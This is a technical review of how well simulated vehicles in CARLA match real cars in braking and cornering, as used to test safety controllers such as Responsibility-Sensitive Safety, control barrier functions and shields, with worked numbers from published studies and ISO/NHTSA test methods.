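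*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) proves that the cars do not collide if the gap exceeds d and the rear car responds as prescribed. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. The formula still holds when the two rates are equal, as in the 17.1 m case, but it can fail when the rear car brakes harder. With 8 m/s² for the rear car and 3 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives a gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 1.25 m before its stronger brakes take effect, so a car following at 1 m would hit the one in front. An experimenter who enters CARLA's full braking as the rear car's guaranteed rate could therefore set too short a gap without noticing.

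The front car's maximum braking rate, b<sub>f</sub>, has to be assumed, because nobody in the rear car can know how hard the front car will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof fails if it brakes harder than b<sub>f</sub>. A higher b<sub>f</sub> covers more cases but makes the driving overly cautious. With no limit, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. That requires a gap of 65.4 m in the example, which is too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, and they allow different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. Engineers can measure the rear car's braking rate, because the car is their own.

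The response time can also be measured. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied cars that can hand their route planning to a server over a mobile network. They made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed its reaction over 500 runs. For the RSS formula they used the 99th-percentile time, which was 0.319 s when the car did its own planning and 0.450 s when the server did it. On their real car they had to add time for the sensors and object detection, and they added another 0.3 s to provoke more critical situations. Without that 0.3 s, the real car's response time with on-board planning was 0.489 s. With the other values from the worked example, going from 0.319 s to 0.489 s raises the safe gap from 34.7 m to 40.0 m.

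Dehler and colleagues defend the 99% figure by noting that their software runs about ten times a second, so one slow cycle is soon followed by a normal one. This is reasonable for a software delay but would not be for brakes, because brakes that are weak at the start of a stop usually stay weak until the end.

To match the rule in CARLA, an 1,800 kg car with wheels of 0.33 m radius needs a total brake torque of 1,800 × 4 × 0.33 = 2,376 Nm, or 594 Nm per wheel, to decelerate at 4 m/s². Lowering the friction coefficient µ to 0.41 would also hold the car to 4 m/s², but it would leave no grip for steering during the stop. The experimenter should change the torque if the 4 m/s² stands for comfortable braking, as it does for Hasuo, or µ if it stands for a wet road.

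A simulated test of the 40.4 m gap gives little information about the real car's brakes. With CARLA's generic brakes and grip, the rear car slows at about 10 m/s² and stops with about 33 m to spare, even if the real car would have crashed. With the brakes tuned to 4 m/s², the theorem already predicts that the car will stop in time. The test shows the crash only if someone already knows that the real car reaches only 3 m/s² and has entered that value in CARLA.

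### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula that gives a positive number when the car is in a safe state and a negative number when it is not. For a car that must stay inside a virtual fence, the number can be the distance to the fence. The controller limits how fast this number may fall, so the car may drive towards the fence but must approach more slowly the nearer it gets. A program called a safety filter enforces the limit by predicting the result of each command from the driver or driving software. If the number would fall too fast, the filter picks the command closest to the original that keeps within the limit.

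In its discrete form the limit is

h<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − γ)h<sub>now</sub>

where h is the barrier number and γ is the fraction of it that the car may use up in one look-ahead period.

Distance alone does not account for the extra room a faster car needs to stop. Engineers can include this by using h = distance − v²/(2b), where b is the deceleration they assume. It plays the same role as b<sub>r</sub> in RSS. If b is set to 8 m/s² but the car achieves only 6 m/s², a car that starts braking from 20 m/s at h = 0 stops 8.3 m past the fence.

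Yu and Scheidegger's filter uses only distance and looks 0.3 s ahead. With their standard γ of 0.4, the car must keep at least 60% of its current distance to the fence over that period. Ignoring a fixed minimum margin in their formula, a car heading straight for the fence at 20 m/s covers 6 m in 0.3 s, so the filter acts only when the fence is 15 m away. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 25 m, so the filter has to steer the car away, and the result depends on cornering grip as well as the brakes.

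### A geofence controller and its tuned cars

PCARNN–DCBF predicts the car's motion with a bicycle model and corrects the prediction with small neural networks. The prediction has two parts, which are what the car would do without any command and an effect proportional to the steering and braking commands. This structure keeps the search for the nearest permitted command small enough to solve in every control cycle. If the search fails, the car brakes fully. The calculation also allows the filter to break the limit at a heavy penalty, so the limit is not absolute even in theory.

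The tests used two simulated cars in CARLA 0.9.15, an electric Audi e-tron and a petrol Lincoln MKZ. According to an appendix, tyre friction, brake torque limits and stiffness were tuned so that the cars' maximum deceleration and cornering acceleration matched the assumptions behind the barrier function. According to the next sentence of the appendix, the Audi kept CARLA's default chassis and tyres.

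Both statements can be true only in certain cases. Perhaps the default Audi already matched the assumptions. Perhaps the researchers tuned only its brake torque, which is neither a chassis nor a tyre setting, in which case its cornering limit is still CARLA's default. Or they may have adjusted the assumptions to fit the Audi. The paper does not list the tuned values, so readers cannot tell which of these happened or rebuild the cars.

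The Lincoln's physical parameters came from OPV2V, a dataset for research on how connected cars can share what they sense. Its engine and transmission values came from a related project. The title of the source cited for those values describes them as CARLA 0.9.15 vehicle parameters, so they probably originated in CARLA rather than on a test track.

The paper gives one number for the brakes, a maximum force of about 11,979 newtons in the training data. It omits the cars' masses, which are needed to convert that force to a deceleration. The production cars weigh roughly 2,500 kg (Audi) and 1,700 kg (Lincoln). If the simulated ones weigh about the same, the limit is 4.8 m/s² for the Audi and 7.0 m/s² for the Lincoln. Both are below what a good car reaches on dry asphalt, so this braking force is conservative for a dry road. But the same force cannot give two cars of such different mass the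 same deceleration, and the paper does not explain whether the assumed limit differed between them.

Yu and Scheidegger also flattened the steering curve. The default they cite halves the steering angle as the car picks up speed, and they replaced it with a constant so that the controller could use the full angle at any speed. This is sensible, since an ordinary car's wheels can turn equally far at any speed and tyre grip limits how sharply the car can corner. But it makes the simulated tyre grip more important. If the Audi's grip was left anywhere near CARLA's generic default, that grip and the full steering angle would together let it swerve in ways that would make a real Audi slide.

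The paper's main score, CF1, runs from 0 to 1. A controller scores higher when it intervenes in scenarios where the car would otherwise have left the fenced area and stays passive in those where the car would have remained inside. It scores lower when it intervenes but the car leaves anyway. The Audi drove 397 test scenarios, of which 145 would have ended outside the fence without intervention. The Lincoln drove 258, of which 98 would have. The table shows each method's best score when it could both brake and steer.

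| Method of predicting the car's motion | Audi e-tron | Lincoln MKZ |
|---|---|---|
| PCARNN | 0.935 | 0.922 |
| Bicycle model plus an unstructured neural correction | 0.913 | 0.748 |
| Neural network alone (neural ODE) | 0.910 | 0.771 |
| Bicycle model with refined steering geometry (Ackermann) | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Plain bicycle model | 0.850 | 0.832 |

PCARNN has a clear lead over the plain bicycle model, but its lead over the bicycle model with refined steering geometry is much smaller, at 0.039 for the Audi and 0.017 for the Lincoln. PCARNN's best score for the Audi is also sensitive to γ. It falls from 0.935 at a γ of 0.45 to 0.901 at 0.46 and 0.896 at 0.48, the same as the refined bicycle model's score. The detailed results list the refined bicycle model at only one γ, 0.40, while PCARNN's figure is the best of several. Modest differences in tuning could therefore change the ranking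 at the top.

The scores dropped when the controllers could only brake. On the Audi, PCARNN with the barrier function scored between 0.60 and 0.62. A simple rule that simulates a full emergency stop and brakes if the car would end up outside scored 0.82 with the plain bicycle model. These results fit the calculation for 20 m/s, in which a filter that looks only 0.3 s ahead starts braking too late.

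In the Audi's best configuration, the median closest distance to the fence was 0.47 m. Yu and Scheidegger count a small positive distance as good because it means the controller interfered no more than necessary. Such a small distance also leaves little room for an error in the brakes. At 4.8 m/s², a car stops from 10 m/s in 10.4 m, and with 5% less deceleration it needs another 0.55 m.

### How much of the test comes from CARLA

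The controller depends on the simulator for more than its tuned limits. Its neural corrections were trained on about 1.25 million data points from 420 CARLA scenarios, so they reproduce the behaviour of CARLA's tyres, including any that real tyres lack. While running, the controller also reads its steering and force limits from the simulator, which adjusts them to the car's current state. A real car on a winter road has no interface that returns the braking force currently available, so a team would have to estimate it.

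CARLA's brakes also affected which scenarios were tested. Yu and Scheidegger placed the car at a random point inside the fence and kept the scenario only if full braking could stop it there. This filter is fair because it removes starts from which a controller could not recover, but which starts it removes depends on the brakes. From 20 m/s, a car stops in 42 m at a deceleration of 4.8 m/s² and in 82 m on packed snow with a µ of 0.25. If the car starts 60 m from the fence, braking alone is enough in the first case but not on the snow.

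There is still a good case for matching the simulated car to the safety argument's assumptions. A mathematical safety argument might show that a car stays inside a given area if it can brake at a certain rate. If a simulated car that brakes less well leaves the area, the failure doesn't show whether the algorithm works, because the condition was not met. Once the limits match, any remaining failure must come from something else, such as the look-ahead period, the time step, the prediction or a programming error. Matching also removes oddities of the simulator that could cause false alarms, such as a steering range that shrinks with speed.

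Matching does not decide the outcome in advance. Yu and Scheidegger matched only the two limits. CARLA still determined how quickly the tyre forces build up, how load moves between the wheels, and how braking and cornering interact, and the bicycle model represents none of this well. The plain bicycle model performed worse than PCARNN even though both were tested on the same tuned cars, so the experiment tested how well each method works with an imperfect model.

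Matching the simulated car to the safety argument makes the argument's assumption true by construction. The simulated car will have whatever deceleration the argument assumes, so the test cannot reveal that a real car falls short. Running more scenarios would not help, because they would all use the same simulated brakes. The test supports only the conditional claim that if a car can reach these limits, the controller will keep it inside the area about as often as it did in simulation. This claim is useful if the tuned values are published, because only then can anyone measure whether a given Audi or Lincoln reaches them. The paper's results are therefore decent evidence about the algorithm but very weak evidence about either car.

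Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that they tested only in simulation, with a fixed boundary and no other moving road users, and that the effects of tyres, load transfer and low friction can be stronger on real vehicles. They also describe the look-ahead period and the limit on approaching the fence as engineering choices, with no formal proof that a permitted command will always exist. They say their next step is to test on a physical vehicle in low-friction winter conditions.

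That would be a demanding test of the matched limits. At a µ of 0.25, a 2,500 kg car can brake with at most 6,100 newtons and a 1,700 kg car with about 4,200. If a controller still assumed 11,979 newtons, its assumed braking force would be two to three times the force available. A dry track would be a much easier test because the tyres could supply the full force.

### Safety models that underestimate the brakes

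Other researchers deliberately have the safety argument assume weaker brakes than the simulated car has. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes shields that override unsafe driving commands, like the one in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. He altered CARLA's standard driver to drive more recklessly and had it approach either a junction with another car or a crossing with pedestrians. The shield's coarse model of the car uses half-second time steps and allows only coasting, accelerating at 2 m/s² or braking at 2 m/s². He says this model overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking.

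By this model, a car at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop, four times as far as if it braked at 8 m/s². A shield that is safe with such weak brakes has a large margin on a dry road, and the car could still brake hard enough with a µ of just over 0.2. The CARLA runs are also a slightly better test than matched runs, because the simulated car differs from the model as a real car would. In these experiments the shields prevented every collision, even when they received information about the other car up to 1.5 s late.

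Using 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking is less cautious than it looks. Many ordinary cars can accelerate harder than that from low speed, so the figure overestimates acceleration only if the driving program never uses full throttle. The junction model also applies the same limits to the other car. Underestimating braking is cautious for one's own car, but another car that brakes harder than the model allows can stop somewhere the shield does not account for. RSS avoids this by assuming weak brakes for the rear car and strong brakes for the front car.

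Caution also makes the car brake early and often for dangers that never arise, because at 10 m/s the shield has to allow 25 m for a stop that takes about 6 m at 8 m/s². Cano Córdoba concedes that this limits performance and may reduce users' trust in the system. He adds that the shield's behaviour is undefined once the real situation falls outside the model. In his runs, the car occasionally reached states where the shield had no safe action, although no collision followed. He attributes this to the coarse steps.

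For a car in a parking lot, he took a less strict approach. He based the car model on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a test car called Simrod. He added some randomness to allow for the coarse steps and let the shield intervene only when the probability of a collision passed a threshold. This avoids much of the unnecessary braking, but it gives up the large built-in margin, so the shield's safety depends much more on how accurately the digital twin reproduces the car's braking.

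## Checking braking distance

A safety argument that assumes a car can brake at 4 m/s² needs evidence that the car can. The simplest test is a straight stop on a level road, first with the simulated car and then with the real one. The test involves no steering, traffic or driving software, so any difference between the two stops must come from the tyres, the brakes, the timing or the measurement.

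### Running the test

ISO's *Passenger cars — Stopping distance at straight-line braking with ABS* (2022) is the standard for the physical half of the comparison. The test is open-loop, which means that the tester applies the brakes in a fixed way whatever the car does. The simulated half can follow the same pattern:

1. Choose at least two starting speeds, set the road surface, the car's load and the physics time step, and read the settings back from the simulated car.
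2. Bring the car to a steady speed on a straight, level road, release the throttle and command full braking in a single step.
3. At every time step, record the brake command, the speed of the car and of each wheel, the deceleration and the distance. On the real car, record pedal force or brake pressure instead of the command.
4. Measure the distance from the brake command to standstill.
5. Repeat the real stop about ten times. CARLA reproduces an identical run exactly, so vary the starting speed and the time step there instead.
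6. Compare the results with stops by the same car, with the same tyres and load, on the same surface.

Testers can measure real braking distances with fairly simple equipment. *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (Greibe, 2007) describes Danish trials in which each test car towed a small wheel and a laptop logged time and pedal pressure every 10 cm. Army testers working for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used a similar wheel and started measuring when the brake lights came on, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Braking Information*. The simulated and real measurements should start at the same event, because a 0.1 s mismatch changes the measured distance by 2.2 m at 80 km/h.

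Drivers rarely brake from exactly the intended speed, so testers multiply the measured braking distance by the square of the ratio of intended to actual speed. A stop from 81 km/h is about 2.5% longer than one from 80 km/h.

Checking braking distance from one starting speed is not enough, because tyre grip on a wet road falls as speed rises. The Danish road standards that Greibe set out to check use an average friction coefficient (µ) of 0.38 for a wet stop from 50 km/h and 0.28 for one from 130 km/h. If a simulator were tuned to the 50 km/h value and µ stayed constant, the car would stop from 130 km/h in 175 m, whereas the Danish standards give 234 m.

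### Peak, mean, delay and distance

Two cars can have the same stopping distance from one speed and still brake differently. Suppose one car brakes at a constant 8.7 m/s² as soon as it gets the command, while another does nothing for 0.35 s and then brakes at 12 m/s². From 80 km/h, both stop in 28.3 m. But with an obstacle 20 m ahead, the first car hits it at 43 km/h and the second at 51 km/h. From 40 km/h, the first stops in 7.1 m and the second needs 9.0 m.

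The experimenter should therefore compare peak deceleration, mean deceleration, delay and distance. A high peak can mean that the simulated tyres have too much grip, but a single jolt in the log can also produce one. Mean deceleration, calculated as v²/(2d) from the starting speed v and the distance d, measures the braking the car sustained. The delay is the time the software and brakes took to respond. Distance reflects all of these and determines whether the car hits something.

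The ISO method makes a similar distinction. It gives a mean deceleration and a stopping distance corrected to an initial speed of 100 km/h, and testers can separately report how far the car travelled while the braking force was building up.

If the four numbers differ from the real car's, wheel data can help show why. Blakqori and Kotur (2024), in *Virtual Verification Framework for Vehicle Motion Systems*, compared a simulation with a real test car at the carmaker Zeekr, plotting brake pressure, slip and speed for each wheel during anti-lock braking. They linked the differences to the tyre model and to the different sampling rates of the simulated and real sensors.

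### Three simulated stops from 80 km/h

*OSC2Runner* presents a program that translates scenarios written in OpenSCENARIO, a standard language, into CARLA runs. One test consists of three straight-line stops from 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). The developers calculated how far the car would travel if it braked at its peak deceleration throughout, then compared this with the distance in CARLA. The last column adds the mean deceleration, which for the first stop is 22.2² ÷ (2 × 28.3) = 8.7 m/s².

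| Stop | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Distance calculated from the peak (m) | Distance in CARLA (m) | Mean deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, full braking | 12.0 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 8.7 |
| Dry, gentle braking | 2.5 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 2.6 |
| Friction set to 0.4, full braking | 3.5 | 70.5 | 125.4 | 2.0 |

In the full stop on a dry road, the car needed 7.7 m more than calculated. It covers that distance in 0.35 s at its initial speed, so a short delay before the brakes act could explain the gap. If the braking force instead rose steadily from zero, the rise would have to last about 0.7 s, because a gradual build-up adds about half as much distance as a delay of the same length. The developers attribute the gap to actuator delay and weight transfer, and a delay of this size is plausible. Some of the gap may come from their software, since in another of their tests 0.1 s passed between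 one car's signal and the other car's reaction.

The gentle stop was 3.5 m shorter than calculated. The developers attribute this to air resistance and the gradual onset of braking, but a gradual onset makes a stop longer. Air resistance is also an unlikely explanation, because the controller was already holding the car's total deceleration at 2.5 m/s². A slightly low starting speed would be enough to explain the difference, since a car braking at 2.5 m/s² from 78.5 km/h stops in about 95 m.

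The stop with friction set to 0.4 is much harder to explain, because its excess of 54.9 m corresponds to about 2.5 s of travel at the initial speed, far too long for an actuator delay. The controller issued the same braking command as in the dry stop, and brakes do not respond more slowly on a slippery road. If the delay was again 0.35 s, it accounts for 7.7 m and leaves 47 m unexplained.

The developers call these gaps "the strongest validation of the architecture's physical fidelity", but the gaps do not support that conclusion because nobody measured a physical car. The calculated distances use the peak decelerations from the same simulated stops, so the comparison shows only that the simulated car did not brake at its peak rate throughout. By the developers' reasoning, a longer and less realistic stop would be better evidence of fidelity. The tests do show that the program passes the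 friction setting to CARLA and that the car then brakes less hard, which is useful evidence that the code works.

### Possible causes of the 125 m stop

If the car had used all the grip that a µ of 0.4 allows, it would have stopped in 63 m. The published plots show speed, throttle, acceleration and distance, but not the brake command or the wheel speeds. With a fuller log, the developers could distinguish between at least four possible causes of the longer stopping distance.

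| Possible cause | What to log | Stopping distance this cause alone would give |
|---|---|---|
| The wheels locked | Speed of each wheel | About 70 m if a locked tyre loses a tenth of its grip |
| The road material reduced the grip further | The friction value on each wheel and that of the road material | 90 m if the material multiplies grip by 0.7 |
| The controller eased off the brake | Brake command | 125 m if the command averaged about a sixth of full braking |
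| The car was going faster than 80 km/h | Speed at the brake command | 125 m from 107 km/h at 3.5 m/s² |

Locked wheels are a weak explanation for the long braking distance. CARLA's generic PhysX tyre doesn't lose force when the wheel locks, so the vehicle would still stop in about 63 m. Even a real tyre would have to lose half its grip to account for the extra distance.

The controller could explain the result only if it behaved very differently from the developers' description. Brakes that can slow the car at 12 m/s² need only about a third of their full force to use all the grip at a µ of 0.4, so the controller could remove much of the braking force without lengthening the stop.

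The developers also mention hydroplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyre off the road. However, rain in CARLA changes how the road looks but does not affect the tyre forces.

A mean deceleration of 2.0 m/s² is about what a µ of 0.2 would allow. Perhaps the tyres had only half the grip set in the script, and the peak of 3.5 m/s² was a brief spike. Repeating the stop with friction settings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would be a simple way to investigate. If tyre grip limits the stop and the setting works as intended, each halving of the setting should roughly halve the mean deceleration.

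### Stopping distances of real cars

In the NHTSA tests, professional drivers braked each of ten vehicles to a stop from 100 km/h, ten times for each combination of surface (dry or wet asphalt) and load (light or full). Nine vehicles had anti-lock brakes on all four wheels. When lightly loaded, these nine stopped in 43.1 to 52.0 m on the dry surface and 45.8 to 60.6 m on the wet one. The table lists these distances, scaled to 80 km/h, beside those from the simulated stops. The scaling slightly underestimates the real stopping distances, because the distance a car covers while its braking force builds up grows only in proportion to speed.

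| Stop from 80 km/h | Friction coefficient (µ) | Mean deceleration (m/s²) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, dry (*OSC2Runner*) | not stated | 8.7 | 28.3 |
| Nine real vehicles, dry (NHTSA) | 0.89–0.95 | 7.4–9.0 | 28–33 |
| Nine real vehicles, wet (NHTSA) | 0.85–0.88 | 6.4–8.4 | 29–39 |
| Danish design value, wet (Greibe) | 0.34 | 3.3 | 74 |
| Simulated, friction set to 0.4 (*OSC2Runner*) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 125.4 |
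| Calculated for ice | 0.1 | 1.0 | 252 |

The decelerations for the real vehicles are calculated from their braking distances. NHTSA's own deceleration figures are about 7% lower and match the distances only if the stops began at 60 mph (97 km/h). In that case, the real distances in the table should be about 7% longer.

The simulated dry stop has a realistic braking distance, but its peak deceleration of 12.0 m/s² is unrealistic. That deceleration requires a friction coefficient of at least 1.22, well above the 0.89 to 0.95 that a friction-measuring trailer recorded on the test surface. The simulated car probably has too much grip, and its slow start to braking offsets this at 80 km/h. The two errors would not cancel as closely at other speeds.

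The simulated wet stop is far longer than the real ones, but part of the difference comes from the choice of µ. The NHTSA testers used good asphalt, where water lengthened the average stop by only about 9%. A µ of 0.4 represents a much more slippery road. Road designers plan for such conditions, and the Danish standards give a braking distance of 74 m from 80 km/h. An American design guide that Greibe cites gives 73 m, based on a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which about 90% of drivers exceed. The simulated car still needed 50 m more than either figure.

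Neither the Danish nor the NHTSA tests covered ice. Friction on ice varies greatly with temperature, so the table's µ of 0.1 is only a rough value. An experimenter who wants to make a claim about winter braking should measure stopping distances on the surface the claim covers.

Real stopping distances also vary from day to day, which limits how closely it makes sense to match a simulator to them. NHTSA used one car, a Pontiac Grand Am, for repeated checks over six weeks. Its daily average dry stopping distance ranged from 42.6 to 45.7 m, excluding a damp day and a day when the testers had just rotated its tyres. Stops on the same day usually differed much less. If an engineer tunes a simulated car to within 0.1 m of one day's average, the next day's average may be 2 m away.

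Braking distance varies more between different vehicles. On the same dry asphalt, the longest stop among the nine lightly loaded vehicles was 21% longer than the shortest. *VehDyn* uses CarSim for vehicle motion rather than treating CARLA's own physics as a reference. Its braking distances differed little between five vehicle types at the same µ and speed, as expected when grip rather than the brakes limits deceleration. Real vehicles also differ in their tyres and anti-lock systems, so a single µ for the road cannot predict every car's stopping distance.

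Load also affects braking distance. A Ford Expedition, a large sport utility vehicle, stopped in 52.0 m when dry and lightly loaded and in 67.0 m when wet and fully loaded, as its mean deceleration fell from 7.4 to 5.8 m/s². Some hydroplaning affected the wet stops. If the car may drive wet and fully loaded, the lower deceleration is the relevant one for a guaranteed braking rate, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

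### Anti-lock brakes and build-up time

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) make stopping distance depend much less on how hard the driver presses the pedal. In the NHTSA tests, pressing harder made no difference once ABS was active. The Grand Am stopped in 43.9 m with average pedal forces below 670 newtons and in 44.0 m with forces above 1,110 newtons.

The tenth vehicle, a Dodge pickup, had anti-lock brakes only at the rear. To keep the front wheels from locking, its drivers had to limit the pedal force to about 110 to 155 newtons. Its average dry stop without a load was 60.7 m, the longest of the ten. The whole difference cannot be due to the missing front ABS, because the pickup also differed from the other vehicles in other ways. But a car without ABS in CARLA presents the same problem, since full braking may lock the wheels and braking too gently may leave grip unused.

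ABS also adjusts to changing grip during a stop. In a separate study of light vehicles, NHTSA found that the peak friction coefficient keeps rising as a vehicle slows. A driver who holds the pedal force constant leaves more and more of this grip unused, whereas ABS lets the braking force rise with it. A CARLA tyre with a fixed µ doesn't reproduce this increase, so an engineer can match the total stopping distance and still get the speed wrong partway through the stop.

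Brakes have to build up force before ABS can help. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving videos with realistic vehicle motion, ramps up brake pressure over 0.5 s. At 80 km/h, a steady rise over that time adds about 5.6 m to the stopping distance. CARLA users who add such a ramp to their brake commands should base it on a measured build-up time.

How a driver presses the pedal also affects the build-up. The NHTSA testers sorted stops into four classes by how quickly the pedal force rose. Of the 43 stops in the slowest class, 29 were among the three longest in their set of about ten. The testers removed these stops from the final results to measure the vehicle rather than the driver. This makes sense for automated driving too, as long as the automated system presses the brake as quickly as the drivers did in the remaining stops, which engineers have to measure separately.

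### A truck model compared with track tests

Salaani, Rao and colleagues (2021) provide a more complete example of a braking check in *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model*. Working for NHTSA, they modelled an 11.8-tonne truck with air brakes and connected the simulation to a test bench with real brake lines and a real ABS controller, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop. The computer used brake pressures measured on the bench to calculate how the truck would slow down. They then compared the simulation with six track stops from each of two speeds.

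| | Track, 48.3 km/h | Simulation, 48.3 km/h | Track, 96.6 km/h | Simulation, 96.6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance (m) | 15.8 | 15.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Steady deceleration (m/s²) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Build-up time (s) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The distances agree to within about 1%. At the lower speed, however, two errors partly cancel, so comparing distances alone would miss them. Braking built up 0.2 s faster in the simulation than in the real vehicle, which shortened the stop by about 1.4 m, but the simulation's lower steady deceleration lengthened it by about 0.8 m.

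Salaani and colleagues measured the error over the whole stop by averaging the track runs and subtracting the simulated value from this average at each moment. For 95% of the data, the distance error was within 0.40 m at the lower speed and 0.74 m at the higher one. The corresponding limits for deceleration were 2.1 and 1.4 m/s², which are large compared with steady values of 5 to 7 m/s². Salaani and colleagues also calculated how often the simulation met a chosen tolerance. At the higher speed, the simulated speed was within 2 km/h of the track average for 89.5% of the data.

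Salaani and colleagues conclude that the model is suitable for predicting stopping distance and speed under full braking, but less so for predicting deceleration, where its suitability is limited. Reporting validity separately for each quantity is useful because a model can be accurate enough to predict whether a truck hits an obstacle but too inaccurate to judge how comfortable the stop is. They also warn that full-braking tests do not show how well the model handles gentler stops.

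The track data limit how precisely anyone can judge the model. The six corrected distances from 96.6 km/h ranged from 69.2 to 81.5 m, and the last four stops were all shorter than the first two. With this much variation, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 5 m either way. The simulated distance was only 0.8 m from the average, but one 4 m off would also have fallen within the interval. Salaani and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for this kind of comparison.

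The truck's results also show why one test speed is not enough. It braked at 7.0 m/s² from the lower speed but only 5.2 m/s² from the higher one. An engineer who measured only the slower stops and assumed the same deceleration at 96.6 km/h would have predicted a distance of about 56 m, which is 18 m too short.

Salaani and colleagues adjusted the brake torque curves to bring the simulated acceleration, speed and stopping distance closer to the measurements, so part of this exercise was, by the usual definition, calibration rather than validation. They also list only one set of stops at each speed. The close match therefore shows that the model can reproduce those stops, but is weaker evidence that it can predict new ones.

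An engineer can avoid this by tuning the model at some speeds and testing it at others. *muSync-GS* adjusted some of the model's 40 calibration values to reduce errors in speed and stopping distance, then tested the model at four starting speeds that had not been used for tuning. But the reference was CarSim, so this checks how well one simulation reproduces another. The same split would work with stops by a real car.

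A model of a car in good condition may also be inaccurate for a car with worn or faulty brakes. *Adaptation of TruckSim Models to Simulate Experimental Heavy Truck Hard Braking Test Data* (Deng, Dunn and colleagues, 2010) compared simulated and real stops by a tractor-trailer, using data from a test programme on partly degraded brakes. The tests covered two speeds and three loads, up to 36 tonnes. To support a claim that automated driving remains safe after a partial brake failure, engineers would need similar tests on the vehicle in question, because they cannot determine how much braking the failure removes from a simulator tuned to brakes in good condition.

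## Checking cornering and handling near the tyre limit

A straight stop loads the tyres in only one direction. Swerving around a pedestrian also depends on sideways tyre force, how the car's weight shifts and how quickly it responds to the steering. Vehicle engineers check these properties with a small set of standard manoeuvres.

### What the standard manoeuvres reveal

In a steady-circle test, a car drives around a fixed circle at rising speeds, or holds its speed while the driver slowly turns the wheel further. In gentle cornering, the bicycle model gives the angle of the front wheels as

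δ = L/R + Ka<sub>y</sub>, with K = (m/L)(l<sub>r</sub>/C<sub>f</sub> − l<sub>f</sub>/C<sub>r</sub>)

L is the distance between the axles, R the radius of the circle, m the mass and a<sub>y</sub> the lateral (sideways) acceleration, which equals v²/R. The centre of mass lies l<sub>f</sub> behind the front axle and l<sub>r</sub> ahead of the rear one. C<sub>f</sub> and C<sub>r</sub> are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear axles. If K is positive, the car understeers, meaning it needs more steering as it goes faster around the same circle. If K is negative, it oversteers and becomes unstable above a certain speed.

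A hypothetical 1,500 kg car has its centre of mass 1.2 m behind the front axle and 1.6 m ahead of the rear one, and each axle has a cornering stiffness of 80,000 newtons per radian. On a circle of 40 m radius, at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², its front wheels must be turned 4.6°, including 0.6° due to understeer. The same car with stiffnesses of about 106,700 at the front and 120,000 at the rear needs the same angle, so an engineer who compares only steering angles would miss a 50% error in rear tyre stiffness. Measuring the sideslip angle, between where the car points and where it is going, would expose the error, because it is 0.45° for the original car and 1.06° for the stiffer one.

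At higher speeds the tyre force levels off, so the formula no longer holds and the test shows the handling limit. With a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.9, a car can go around a circle of 40 m radius at no more than 68 km/h. A CARLA car with the generic grip could go faster, until it tipped over at about 86 km/h for the dimensions used earlier.

In a step-steer test, the driver or a steering robot turns the wheel quickly to a fixed angle and holds it there. Engineers measure how long the car takes to respond and whether it overshoots before settling. The response depends on delays in the steering and tyres and on the car's yaw inertia, its resistance to being turned, which has no effect in a steady circle. At 100 km/h, a car that responds 0.1 s late travels another 2.8 m before it starts to turn.

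Engineers use the sine-with-dwell test to evaluate electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a spin. To provoke a spin, a robot steers one way and then the other in a single wave at 0.7 cycles per second, but holds the steering wheel still for half a second at the second peak. Engineers repeat the test with increasing steering angles, in one series starting to the left and in another to the right.

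A double lane change is closer to what an automated car might do in an emergency. The car swerves into the next lane and back between cones, and the return swerve begins while the body is still leaning and turning from the first. The test therefore shows how load transfer and tyre forces build up and reverse. But the driver steers according to where the car is, so the result depends on the driver as well as the car. The manoeuvre is therefore useful for testing complete driving software but poor at identifying a wrong chassis setting.

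### How ISO compares simulated and measured responses

ISO 19364 (ISO, 2016) covers the steady circle, ISO 19365 (ISO, 2016) covers sine with dwell, and ISO 22140 (ISO, 2021) covers step steer and other quick steering inputs. None of the three covers the double lane change.

| Standard | What engineers compare | When the simulation passes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 19364 | Steering-wheel angle, sideslip and roll angle, each plotted against lateral acceleration | The measurements fall inside a band drawn around the simulated curve |
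| ISO 22140, single inputs | Response times, overshoot, and response per degree of steering | The percentage errors are within tolerance |
| ISO 22140, repeated or random inputs | Size and timing of the response at each steering frequency | The measured curve falls inside a band around the simulated one |
| ISO 19365 | Samples at a few specified points in each run, and the run in which stability control first intervenes | The differences are within tolerance |

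For ISO 22140, testers drive the real car through each manoeuvre at least three times, then feed the measured steering-wheel angle and speed into the simulation. In CARLA, the experimenter has to convert that angle to a steering command. With the generic 70° maximum and a flat steering curve, a front-wheel angle of 4.6° corresponds to a command of about 0.066.

Steady turning should be tested before sine with dwell. ISO advises against using a simulation for sine with dwell if it cannot reproduce steady turning, because errors in steady turning would affect every later phase of the manoeuvre.

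All three standards forbid engineers from manipulating the model's input data to get a better match, but let them adapt it to test conditions such as road friction (µ). This exception is reasonable because µ differs between test tracks, but an engineer who adjusts µ until the simulated car reaches the measured cornering limit can no longer use that limit to detect a wrong tyre model. Measuring µ separately on the same surface would avoid this problem.

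ISO 22140 allows the parties to agree on different tolerances for different uses, so a claim of validation under it means little without the tolerances used. The standard step-steer test starts from a lateral acceleration of only 4 m/s², about 45% of what a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.9 allows. A simulation could pass at that level and still predict the vehicle's motion incorrectly in a swerve at 8 m/s².

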